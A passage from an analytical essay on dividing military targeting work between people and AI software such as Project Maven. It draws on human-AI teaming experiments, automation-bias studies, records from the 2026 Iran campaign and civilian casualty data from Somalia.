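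Other pages cite the figure without its date. The Slop, writing about the 2026 war with Iran, says in the present tense that Maven is around 60 percent accurate. Developments Today presents 60 percent as Maven's targeting accuracy during the Iran campaign, so that roughly two in five of its targets would contain serious errors. The 2024 tests can't support that, because they measured how often software named an object correctly, not the share of wrong entries on a target list. A program that recognizes 60 tanks out of 100 and never calls anything else a tank scores 60 percent, but every target on its list is a tank. Analysts would also have checked the list before anyone fired.

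No newer public measurement of Maven seems to have replaced the 2024 score, which may be why that score keeps circulating. The software has very probably improved since then. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, Kraus (2026) recounts that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong when special operations troops first used it in Somalia, in about 2017. Its accuracy had therefore already changed by the time of the 2024 score.

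Kraus also retells an episode from that early period in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes during a live raid, whom everyone watching the video had missed. A planner who gave all the watching to the better performer would have lost that sighting. Given scores of 84 and 60 percent, at least one of the two would be right on 84 to 100 percent of images, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. Someone would still have to decide which answer to use when the two disagreed.

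More recent research suggests that whether people or machines recognize objects better depends heavily on the image. A team led by Biyu J. He of New York University tested more than 200 neural networks against people on distorted pictures and published the results in September 2026. According to Voss's *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (2026), people did better than the networks when only an object's overall shape was left to go by. The networks relied more on local patterns such as texture. People reliably recognize a cat, for example, even as a rough silhouette (ntv, *KI scheitert oft an simplen Silhouetten*, 2026).

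The study was not military, and software trained on radar or heat images may behave differently. But a camouflage net hides most of a launcher's texture and leaves some of its outline visible. A planner would do better to ask what the enemy is likely to hide than whether machines have overtaken people in perception, as respondents to the 2015 survey thought they had.

### When one performer's output is another's input

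All three DASH sprints tested a single decision and gave participants its starting point. In DASH-2, participants received a target that was already identified, so an otherwise sound plan to bomb a well-drilling rig mistaken for a military target could have counted as valid.

The Air Force began to link the decisions in May 2026, in an experiment called MASH. One tool recommended what to do about a target, a second ranked the weapons, and a third built the plan around the chosen weapon. Different companies wrote the tools, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that one task had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they could finish five or six. The team had also had a week's practice by then, which may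 explain some of the improvement.

Henley gives no viability rate for MASH. Ohlund was still analyzing the data when he spoke to DefenseScoop for *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), and mentioned only a significant gain in speed. Accuracy is more interesting than speed in a chain of tools. If each of three tools is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right in about 73 percent of cases. The figure could be as low as 70 percent if the errors never coincide, or as high as 90 percent if they always do.

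Even this range assumes that each tool performs as well on another tool's output as it did on the clean input of its own test, which may not be true. If the second tool picks the infrared missile on a cloudy day, the third may build a flawless route for it, and judges who score only the third tool will mark the plan correct. A later tool might instead detect the weather problem and send the choice back. Finding out how often each happens requires a test of the whole chain.

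In a further sprint in July 2026, a member of the Space Force led the crew, and the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports no figures for speed or accuracy. Ohlund told Henley that future experiments would use ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to real command, but they make a score like 97 percent harder to calculate because judges may disagree about which plan is right.

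The link from software to officer has the same problem as the links between tools. In DASH-3, people and software each wrote plans from the same briefing. In actual use, an officer would more likely receive the software's plan and decide whether to accept it, and the 48 percent does not measure that skill. Spotting a flaw may be easier than writing a plan, but someone who has never worked with jammers may not see what is wrong with a plan that uses them.

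The DASH-3 scores do show how accurate such a check would have to be. Suppose the software writes 100 plans, 97 of them viable, and the officer replaces every rejected plan with one of their own, which is viable 48 percent of the time. An officer who catches all three bad plans improves the result only if they wrongly reject no more than two of the 97 good ones. If they wrongly reject three, the headquarters would have done slightly better to accept every plan. The check would be far more useful if the officer sent rejected plans back to the software for another attempt, even though neither the officer's score nor the software's would have changed.

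## Experiments on people and machines working together

The DASH-3 scores don't show how well an officer and the software would do together. Researchers outside the military have measured such joint performance many times. Their most informative experiments test the person alone, the AI alone, and the person with the AI on the same task.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 comparisons from 106 such experiments dated 2020 to 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

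People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). In the 315 comparisons where people made decisions and researchers scored accuracy, the pair beat the better of the two 140 times (44 percent).

This result favors Fitts only if a planner knows in advance whether the person or the AI will do better. Such a planner could have given each whole task to the better performer and beaten the average pair. Vaccaro and colleagues identified the better performer from the results, which a planner wouldn't have had. The pairs scored 0.30 higher than the AI alone on average, although that gap could be due to chance. If a headquarters doesn't know whether its analysts or its software are better, perhaps because the last test used an older version of the software, choosing the pair is a reasonable hedge.

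### Who is stronger, and who has the last word

The average hides a large difference between two groups of experiments.

| Comparisons in which | Number | Pair against the better of the two (g) |
|---|---|---|
| The person was better alone | 121 | +0.46 |
| The AI was better alone | 249 | −0.54 |
| People chose among options or gave a number | 336 | −0.27 |
| People created something, such as a text | 34 | +0.19, could be chance |

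Relative strength, which a Fitts list records, therefore predicts fairly well whether a pair will gain or lose, but not in the way the list's users would expect. In the first row, the rule of giving the task to the better performer would have left the AI out and lost a medium-sized gain.

One of the pooled studies shows the pattern clearly because the screen layout, participant pool and AI accuracy were the same across different tasks.

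| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classify pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI made 27 errors in every 100 cases on both tasks. With the birds, people corrected at least 17 of them, since the pair ended up 17 points above the AI. With the hotel reviews, people spoiled four more correct answers than they rescued wrong ones. The general relation is:

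**Accuracy of the pair = A + (1 − A) × c − A × w**

A is the AI's accuracy, c is the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong answer, and w is the chance that the reviewer changes a right answer to a wrong one. The reviewer improves accuracy only if c is more than A ÷ (1 − A) times as large as w. That ratio is 2.7 at 73 percent accuracy and 32 at 97 percent. A reviewer who corrects half of all errors must therefore spoil fewer than about 18 percent of the right answers in the first case, and fewer than 1.5 percent in the second, to improve accuracy. Better software thus makes the reviewer's job harder, even if the reviewer is alert and diligent.

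Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and their results could also be explained by who had the final say. People made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems they studied, so the stronger party usually decided when the person was better at the task, but not when the AI was. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to vary whether the person or the AI makes the final decision.

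These experiments mostly tested the arrangement that armed forces choose when they promise to leave final decisions to people. Armed forces may have good legal and moral reasons for that choice, but they can't assume it improves accuracy, especially on tasks where their software outperforms their staff.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their review for generative AI, which writes text or makes images. In *AutoAnalysis*, they had AI agents search the literature, read the papers and extract the numbers. By October 26, 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 54 experiments, with 171 comparisons, also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI again did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).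 The gap was smaller without eight outlying experiments (g = −0.20).

In the 2024 review, the averages hinted at progress, rising from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to +0.11 for those from 2023. The newer figure does not suggest that this continued, though it covers a different kind of AI. The agents could also have misread some papers. The researchers did the human checks themselves and covered only 30 papers at each stage.

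### What happens when the work is divided

In most of these decision experiments, the person and the AI both did the whole task, and then the person made the final decision. Only three of the 106 experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review divided the work in advance, as Fitts would have done. Together, those three showed a small gain over the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = 0.22), which could easily be due to chance.

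| Task | How the work was divided | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess patients' exercises | Therapists corrected the features the AI used, and the AI then gave the assessment | 75% | 87% | 93% |
| Classify images | The AI kept the images on which it expected to be more confident than the person, and passed on the rest | 67% | 75% | 84% |
| Summarize posts | The AI wrote a draft and the person edited it | 5.8 out of 7 | 4.7 | 5.5 |

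Only the second experiment really allocated work by strength, and it succeeded because it did so image by image. A Fitts list that assigned image classification to machines would have sent every image to the AI and scored 75 percent. The therapists' case looks more like reciprocal interdependence, since the AI's analysis shaped the corrections, which in turn shaped its assessment. In the third experiment, people did worse when given a draft than when starting from an empty page.

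In the first two experiments in the table, the AI was stronger than the person, and it either gave the final answer or decided who would. In both, the person and the AI together did better than either did alone. The three experiments fit the idea that losses come partly from giving the weaker party the final say, but they are too few to settle the question.

In the 2026 update, pairs again did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. The researchers call this analysis exploratory. They tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways. Even so, this result is currently the best statistical support for Fitts's general idea.

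People and machines can also answer separately and have their answers combined. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 realistic written cases. Mixed groups of medical professionals and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because the two make systematically different errors. This is pooled work in Thompson's sense, and it would help little with fuel trucks that both the analyst and the software misidentify.

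### Handing the doubtful cases to a person

The image experiment offers a standard for judging the controller that Lowrance and colleagues proposed for Army targeting, which decides how much of the software's work a person must check. For example, if the commander sets the risk dial at 33 out of 100 and the software is 66 percent confident, the controller treats 33 as half "low" and half "moderate", and 66 as half "moderate" and half "high". These labels form four combinations, each with a weight of one quarter, and a rule for each combination calls for minimum (0), moderate (0.5) or maximum (1) checking. The controller averages the four values. If the average is below 0.25, people check only at the final authorization, and if it is above 0.75, they check every stage. In between, a person steps in if the software's confidence or its estimate of the risk to civilians and friendly troops misses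 a strict threshold.

This avoids a sudden jump when the confidence moves from 69 to 70 percent. But the successful image classifier also estimated how confident the person would be about each picture, which Lowrance's controller does not do. It sends an analyst the cases that are hard for the software, which are not always easier for the analyst. Both may fail to identify a blurred vehicle under a net, and then the handoff wastes time.

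The proposal for future work has a more serious problem. Lowrance and colleagues suggest that the controller could learn from experience, with a reward or penalty depending on whether a person had to correct its decisions. If analysts tend to accept the software's output, they will correct few of its errors, and the controller will learn to request fewer checks. Automation bias would then look like good performance. To avoid this, someone would have to score the decisions against what was actually on the ground.

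### A direct test of the Fitts list

Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025), in *Fitts' List Revisited*, tested the list more directly than any other study discussed here, though on physical work. They asked 26 people to remove damage from a simulated surface by moving a tool over dark patches on a screen and pressing down. Pressing where there was no damage, or none left, created new damage, which the researchers call overblending. They treated positioning the tool as a human strength and applying steady force as a machine strength. Each person tried all four ways of dividing the two subtasks between themselves and a robot arm, in varied order.

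| Who positions / who presses | Median time (seconds) | Median new damage (points) | Usefulness rating (−2 to 2) | Person's own autonomy (1 to 21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person / person | 110 | 0 | 0.18 | 20.5 |
| Person / robot (the Fitts division) | 113 | 21 | 1.04 | 18.5 |
| Robot / person (the reverse) | 109 | 12,368 | −0.01 | 6.5 |
| Robot / robot, with the person supervising | 91 | 5,269 | 0.66 | 4.5 |

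One pixel can take at most 100 points of damage, so the typical trial under the reverse division ruined the equivalent of about 124 pixels, while the Fitts division ruined almost none. People also found the Fitts division less frustrating and less tiring. Mol and colleagues conclude that the Fitts list still holds for this kind of work.

The conclusion holds as a comparison between two ways of splitting the job. But the Fitts division was no faster or more accurate than a person working without the robot's help, though it did save physical effort. Giving the robot the whole job would have been fastest.

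The supervised robot's figures are less informative than they seem. The researchers tuned it to work near the limit of what a person could physically manage, and made it stray off the damaged area at fixed points so that the supervisor had errors to catch. They write that it caused the least new damage overall. The medians don't show this, though its bad trials caused less new damage than those of people working by hand.

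Mol and colleagues suspect that the reverse division did poorly because people had to react to a path they hadn't chosen and couldn't anticipate, so they kept pressing at the wrong moment. If that is correct, the problem was less people's ability to press than how pressing was coordinated with positioning. In coactive design, the missing requirement would be predictability, and the obvious next experiment is to show people the robot's path in advance. If the new damage then disappeared, the joint view would explain the result better than the list does. If it remained, the explanation would be that people are bad at applying steady force, as the list suggests.

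The ratings of autonomy may also matter for targeting. People felt they lost much more control when the robot chose where to work than when it chose how hard to press. By loose analogy, an officer who directs a search and lets software guide the weapon might feel more in control than one who approves targets from a list, even though the second officer formally makes the graver decision.

### What information helps the person

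The pooled experiments can test a central claim of coactive design, that people need to see a machine's reasons and confidence to use its advice well. In the 2024 review, showing either one made no statistically significant difference. Pairs fell short of the better party working alone by 0.25 with an explanation and 0.21 without one. The shortfall was 0.12 when people could see the machine's confidence and 0.29 when they couldn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers give these features less attention. In the 2026 update, however, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

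This result is awkward for the joint view. Its defenders can answer that an explanation of why the software labeled an object a launcher is often the wrong information, and that the date of the image or an earlier colleague's note is more useful to an analyst. They may well be right, but they then have to specify before an experiment which information will matter, because otherwise no result could count against their view.

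Older research supports a related distinction between helping people understand a situation and telling them what to do. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, reviewed the literature using the four stages defined by Parasuraman's group. Automating information gathering, analysis and action tends to bring more benefits and fewer problems than automating the decision. Automated gathering can improve people's understanding of a situation, while automated decisions weaken it, which does the most harm when the machine fails and a person has to take over. People recovered better from such failures when they had taken an active part in the decision.

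Those findings lend some support to the usual military division, in which machines perceive and people judge. They fit both the Fitts list and the joint cognitive systems frame. Fitts's successors developed the four stages to allocate work, but the harm arises because automating one party's task changes what the other party knows. The two kinds of help are also hard to separate in targeting. A ranked list of targets is formally analysis, but it largely determines the decision when an officer has time to look only at the top three.

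### Advice on identifying aircraft

Few experiments have used military tasks, and the largest measured how readily people change their minds. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, participants then received an opinion from a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and trained, and others as still in testing.

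People switched in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Those with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice. With the other variables held at their averages, their predicted chance of switching was 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for people with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn liken this to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to be impressed by a technology but not enough to see its limits.

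People who were better at the task were also less likely to switch after AI advice. Those who got every practice round right switched 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right.

Switching does not by itself show bias, because someone who is guessing should defer to a good adviser. Most of these people were close to guessing; the group averaged 53 percent in practice, when chance would give 50. The advice was no better, because the researchers made it right or wrong at random. If software were right nine times in ten, a person who switched in only half of all disagreements would probably be trusting it too little.

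Among people who had done badly during practice and later switched their answers, the share who switched from wrong to right, rather than from right to wrong, rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent with more background in AI. Experience may therefore have helped people judge which advice to take as well as how much.

### Cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets switched a little over half as often. The summary tables give rates of 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for the public, while the text gives 6.5 and 11.6 percent. The ratio is similar in both.

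The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5 percent of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two (11.7 and 11.4 percent). Neither group responded much to whether the adviser was a person or an AI. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and think military education may be the reason.

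The cadets may have switched less simply because they were better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the public, and the earlier study had found that people who are good at the task switch less. The surveys were also three years apart, a period in which many people first used AI. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would need to compare cadets and civilians who were equally good at recognizing aircraft.

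The cadets' attention to testing is encouraging, and it was sensible given what the researchers had told them. But in this experiment, an "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as any other. In a headquarters, the value of relying on such a label would depend on the testing behind it. A system tested in summer on vehicles in the open, for example, could earn a label that no longer applied in winter.

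The study also gives a rough estimate of *a*, the rate in the launcher example at which people adopt a machine's mistakes. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer against a guide, the public sample followed incorrect AI advice in 9 percent of trials. If they first answered correctly 52 percent of the time, as they did in practice, and half the advice was wrong, then about 26 percent of trials paired a correct first answer with wrong advice. Following the advice in 9 of every 26 such trials would make *a* about 35 percent, close to the one third assumed for the launcher.

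That closeness is partly luck. People who know they are guessing have little reason to resist advice, so trained analysts would probably have a lower value on a task this simple. But the estimate is clearly above zero, so these people's scores without advice would not have predicted how many of their adviser's errors they let through.

Very reliable software may raise the value of *a* again. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A value of *a* measured on one version of the software may therefore be too low for a later, more reliable version.

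### From the laboratory to a headquarters

Most of the participants in these studies had little in common with a targeting staff. In the 2024 review, 164 of the 370 comparisons used crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. In the 2026 update, such workers benefited less from AI than other participants did, so the averages may understate what professionals would gain. The cadets were closer to a targeting staff, but they were students who received a small amount of course credit for a survey that typically took 12 minutes, and nobody died if they called a friendly aircraft hostile. Real stakes might make people more careful, or more willing to shift some of the blame to a machine.

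The experiments also did not include an enemy. An enemy who learns which vehicles fool both the software and the analysts will build more decoys of that kind, so both will be wrong about the same images more often than in a random sample. An analyst and software that together did better than either alone in the laboratory could lose that advantage even if neither got worse at the task.

Scoring is another obstacle, because most of the pooled experiments used a single measure, such as overall accuracy, that counts every error the same. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that it may be worth keeping people in the process if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even when they lower average accuracy. A headquarters could therefore reasonably keep a reviewer who fails the accuracy test above, but it would need evidence that the reviewer stops those errors, which average accuracy can't provide.

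Short sessions also miss the gradual loss of skill that both schools worry about, because it would take months to appear. An armed force could test for this by having some analysts work without the software for one day each month and comparing their scores over a year. The trial would be inexpensive and would show whether the people responsible for catching the machine's errors can still do so.

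## Records of AI targeting systems in service

US forces have used Project Maven's AI on real targets since December 2017. But nobody ran these operations with and without the software under the same conditions, and much of the record is secret. The record is most useful for showing what a whole organization did once it had the software.

### What Maven does and what people confirm

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, a headquarters for rapid deployments, developed its version of the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In these exercises, troops work through a strike from the first search to live fire at practice targets.

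The software brings images and other sensor data from military and commercial sources into one display, and operators choose which algorithms to run on them. It highlights images that may show a target, and intelligence analysts review them. To pursue a detection, someone nominates it as a target. The Pentagon's chief AI officer demonstrated this step with the words "left click, right click, left click", according to Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death*. The target then goes on a shared board, which sorts targets into deliberate, dynamic, in execution and complete, according to the website Flecto's summary of a live demonstration.

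The software can also draft possible courses of action and summarize intelligence reports, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that a system of this kind can prioritize threats for a corps's artillery staff and identify the units best able to attack them. Once a person approves, Maven sends an artillery unit the target data and the order to fire.

| Step | Software | People |
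|---|---|---|
| Collect | Combines the data in one display | Choose the data and the algorithms |
| Detect | Highlights possible targets | Analysts review the highlighted images |
| Nominate | Puts the target on the board | Someone selects the detection |
| Plan | Ranks threats, suggests units, drafts courses of action | Decision-makers choose the targets and the plan |
| Approve | Carries the request through the chain of command | Commander or delegate approves |
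| Engage | Sends the order | The unit fires |
| Assess | Stores the damage assessments | Analysts examine the damage |

This is close to the division a Fitts planner would now recommend, in which machines perceive and people judge. People confirm the strike at several points, but each time they confirm something the software has already selected or arranged. Probasco's outline has no step in which anyone looks through the images the software did not highlight.

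The corps's operators kept some control over the software. When the weather changed and an algorithm's performance dropped, soldiers noticed and worked with the developers to improve it. At other times they switched off algorithms that had become less accurate. In coactive design terms, they could observe the software's state and direct it, at least in an exercise with its engineers present.

Most users will have less help. The U.S. Army has instructors developing a standard eight-hour course for operators. Its training for the trainers ran from February 23 to 27, 2026, and ended the day before the war with Iran began.

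### Twenty people and two thousand

Probasco wrote in 2024 that the corps had shown, using Maven, that it could match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq War. Many people consider that cell the most efficient in US military history. The corps had roughly 20 people in its own cell, whereas the 2003 cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff. Her wording is more careful than the best-known claim about Maven, which is that 20 people now do the work of 2,000. By 2026, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco were writing that the work had "required a team of 2,000", citing only the 2024 study.

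That study is based on interviews with corps members, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024. The researchers also watched one development exercise and received system data from the corps. But Probasco gives no source for either head count, and doesn't say whether "performance" means targets per day, minutes per target or something else. So the figure is best treated as the corps's own estimate, which an outside researcher found credible.

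The two numbers also seem to count different things. The 20 are the people in the cell, and the 2,000 are everyone who helped a cell. If the corps counted its helpers the same way, it would have to include analysts elsewhere, the engineers Palantir placed with the troops, and staff from at least 21 companies that worked on the software. The comparison is also between an exercise and a war, and soldiers firing at practice targets don't have to check whether civilians have moved in nearby.

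Even so, the saving is probably large. Without Maven, Probasco writes, staff collect data, match munitions to targets and request permission by hand, and Army artillery staff have no easy access to satellite images. Much of the saved labor must therefore have gone into passing information from one person to the next, which a Fitts list doesn't include. Critics of Fitts lists could fairly cite this omission, although they usually expect automation to add coordination work, and here it seems to have removed a good deal.

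Army leaders hope to reach a much higher rate of 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to strike or dismiss a target. If 20 people made those decisions and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. If two people had to look at each target, each would have 36 seconds.

### The 2026 campaign against Iran

US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, counted more than 1,250 targets struck in the first 48 hours of Operation Epic Fury against Iran, according to WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the total at more than 13,000 by April 6, the 38th day. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said at a briefing that 4,000 of these were dynamic targets, according to Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran*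 (2026).

Officials have said less about the software. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads the command, promised that humans would always make the final decisions, but DefenseScoop noted that he named no AI system. During the later ceasefire, he said humans are "always in the loop", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. Then in May, the Pentagon's AI chief discussed Maven in written testimony to a House subcommittee, under a heading that included the operation's name (Stanley, 2026).

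Most of the other records come from journalists and analysts. The Washington Post credited AI with helping US forces strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the attack, according to Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). Defense One (2026) reported that Anthropic's chatbot Claude was part of the Maven system used at Central Command. Patricia Brennan, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, writes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that Maven combined intelligence from various sources to identify and prioritize targets, and that Claude added a layer of reasoning.

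The rate of strikes is weak evidence of how long officers spent reviewing each target. Dividing the hours by the number of targets gives a minute or two for each, but about 9,000 of the 13,000 were deliberate targets, and the staff may have prepared many of them long before the war. If both early counts are right, US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day and only about 250 on the second, which fits an opening attack from a prepared list. Most planned airstrikes also go through a planning cycle that doctrine still sets at 72 hours, so when Cooper says that AI turns hours or days into seconds, he can only mean some of the steps.

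Time pressure was probably greatest for the dynamic targets, which averaged about 105 a day. Many teams can work at once, so we can't tell even from this figure how long a review took. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that operators have an "exceedingly small" time to check whether a target is legitimate (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*), but he gave no number.

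Cooper's assurance is also hard to assess without a rejection rate. Officers would be making the final decisions whether they rejected a third of the software's recommendations or one in 1,000. Commanders quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* distinguish between AI that supports the sequence of steps leading to a strike and AI that controls it. The rejection rate would be one of the better signs of which kind a headquarters has, provided someone also checked whether the rejections were right. None of these official statements includes that rate or the number of the 13,000 targets that the software was first to detect.

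### Somalia before and after Maven

The longest public record comes from Somalia, where the monitoring group Airwars has tracked reported US strikes since 2007. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) uses this record to compare the two years before Maven's AI reached an American base there in December 2017 with the two years after. The Intercept published the same analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes its figures. The last row of the table is derived from the first two.

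| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. So roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect the larger number of strikes, and 19 reflect more deaths per strike.

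The share of harmful strikes rose from about nine of 64 to at least 31 of 153, but these numbers are too small to be sure that the risk changed. If the risk had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap of that size roughly one time in four. The growth in the number of strikes is far too large to be due to chance.

Shabibi acknowledges that Maven was not the only change. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also began using private contractors more.

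These changes would affect the data in the same way as the software. Maven was meant to find more targets faster, which should raise the number of strikes, but a lower standard of certainty and a shorter approval process should raise it too. A lower standard should also raise the share of strikes that harm civilians, as would software errors that nobody caught. Some strikes in the "before" period probably also took place under the looser rules, so comparing the two periods doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of either the software or the rules.

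To isolate the effect of AI, a researcher would at least need to know which strikes used it, and the Pentagon keeps that secret. Even a complete list of those strikes might mislead. If officers used Maven mainly in crowded places where people had trouble following a target, the strikes that used it would look worse for reasons unrelated to the software. The best comparison would be between similar bases that operated under the same rules but received Maven at different times.

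Shabibi also writes that there is no evidence that Maven's AI reduced harm. The Somali figures contain no such evidence, but they could hardly have shown a reduction even if there was one. If the software had prevented 10 deaths while the looser rules caused 60, the totals would still have risen. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians, but these figures can't confirm or refute that either.

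Later events suggest that rules can strongly affect how many strikes are launched. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* that US forces launched 124 airstrikes there in 2025, after Trump had loosened the rules again. That was more than under Presidents Bush, Obama and Biden combined. Maven had reached Somalia more than seven years earlier, so its introduction can't explain the jump, though better software may have made the additional strikes easier to carry out.

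In October 2019, US special forces raided Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound in Syria. Most of their surveillance was trained on the compound, but Maven's AI detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat told NPR that he and his two friends were farm workers on their way home. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

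A head-to-head trial would have counted that detection as a success for the machine, but in the raid it forced the commander to judge what the vehicle was when few sensors were free to help. Without the alert, probably nobody would have attacked the car. If the car had been carrying fighters coming to defend the compound, the same alert might have saved American lives. Either way, the value of finding the vehicle depended on whether anyone could identify it in time, which a detection score does not measure.

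### More strikes or more checking

A headquarters that spends less staff time finding targets can use the saved time in several ways. In the invented example below, a headquarters has 100 hours of staff time a day. Without targeting software, each target takes three hours of searching and paperwork and one hour of checking for civilians. The software cuts the three hours to 15 minutes.

| Use of the saved time (invented figures) | Targets per day | Checking per target | Checks that overlook civilians | Targets per day with civilians overlooked |
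|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 25 | 60 minutes | 1 in 20 | 1.25 |
| More targets, same checking | 80 | 60 minutes | 1 in 20 | 4 |
| More targets, less checking | 200 | 15 minutes | 1 in 8 | 25 |
| Same targets, more checking | 25 | 225 minutes | 1 in 50 | 0.5 |
| Same targets and checking, fewer staff | 25 | 60 minutes | 1 in 20 | 1.25 |

In the second row, the number of targets each day on which reviewers overlook civilians more than triples, even though the software searches better than people did and the reviewers check exactly as well as before. A planner who compares people and machines task by task would miss this harm. Economists call a similar pattern the rebound effect, in which a more efficient engine leads people to drive more. The daily figure would overstate the harm if the headquarters would eventually have struck the same targets anyway, because the total by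 the end of the war would then be the same.

The Army's incentives suggest that it would choose more targets. According to Probasco, General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps and later Central Command, judged Maven's developers by how efficient targeting was, and the goal of 1,000 decisions an hour is a goal for output. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. By July 2026, according to an Axios report that O'Connor repeats, Cooper had told Washington that US forces had mostly exhausted the list of targets in Iran, although the war went on. If so, the difficulty of finding and striking targets was no longer what kept the United States from winning.

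Faster targeting also affects work outside targeting itself. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that the campaign revealed the Pentagon needed a better way to plan operations in light of its munitions stocks over the next 90 days. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco similarly write that artillery will run out of ammunition quickly unless resupply speeds up too. Pfaff described this reciprocal dependence between guns and logistics, and a score for each targeting task would not have predicted it.

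The more hopeful reading is that staff can use the time they save to check more. In their study of ammunition planning, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that commanders can use the saved time to respond faster, or to spend longer reviewing plans and exploring alternatives. Software can also prevent some errors. Air planners have often kept their target lists in spreadsheets, with separate copies at different commands. If one command moves a building to the no-strike list, another that is using last week's copy may still attack it. A single shared list makes that less likely, even if nobody spends more time on review.

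Some uses of AI save time for purposes other than striking more targets. The Washington Institute reports that the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with getting threat warnings to aircrews in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. A larger number of strikes also doesn't prove that people checked each one less, because a force could add targets and still give each more attention if the software saved enough time.

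But Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also warn that leaders with capable software may be tempted to cut the people and time available for judgment, and that officers may cross-check less because they assume the system has already done it. They expect the effect on civilians to depend largely on how well leaders manage the software and its human oversight. That seems right, so the extra checking won't happen by default. A commander who wants it has to reserve time for it before someone else uses that time to process more targets. A defender of Fitts could include a minimum review time for each strike in the allocation, but would first have to notice that the time saved can be spent on something other than checking.

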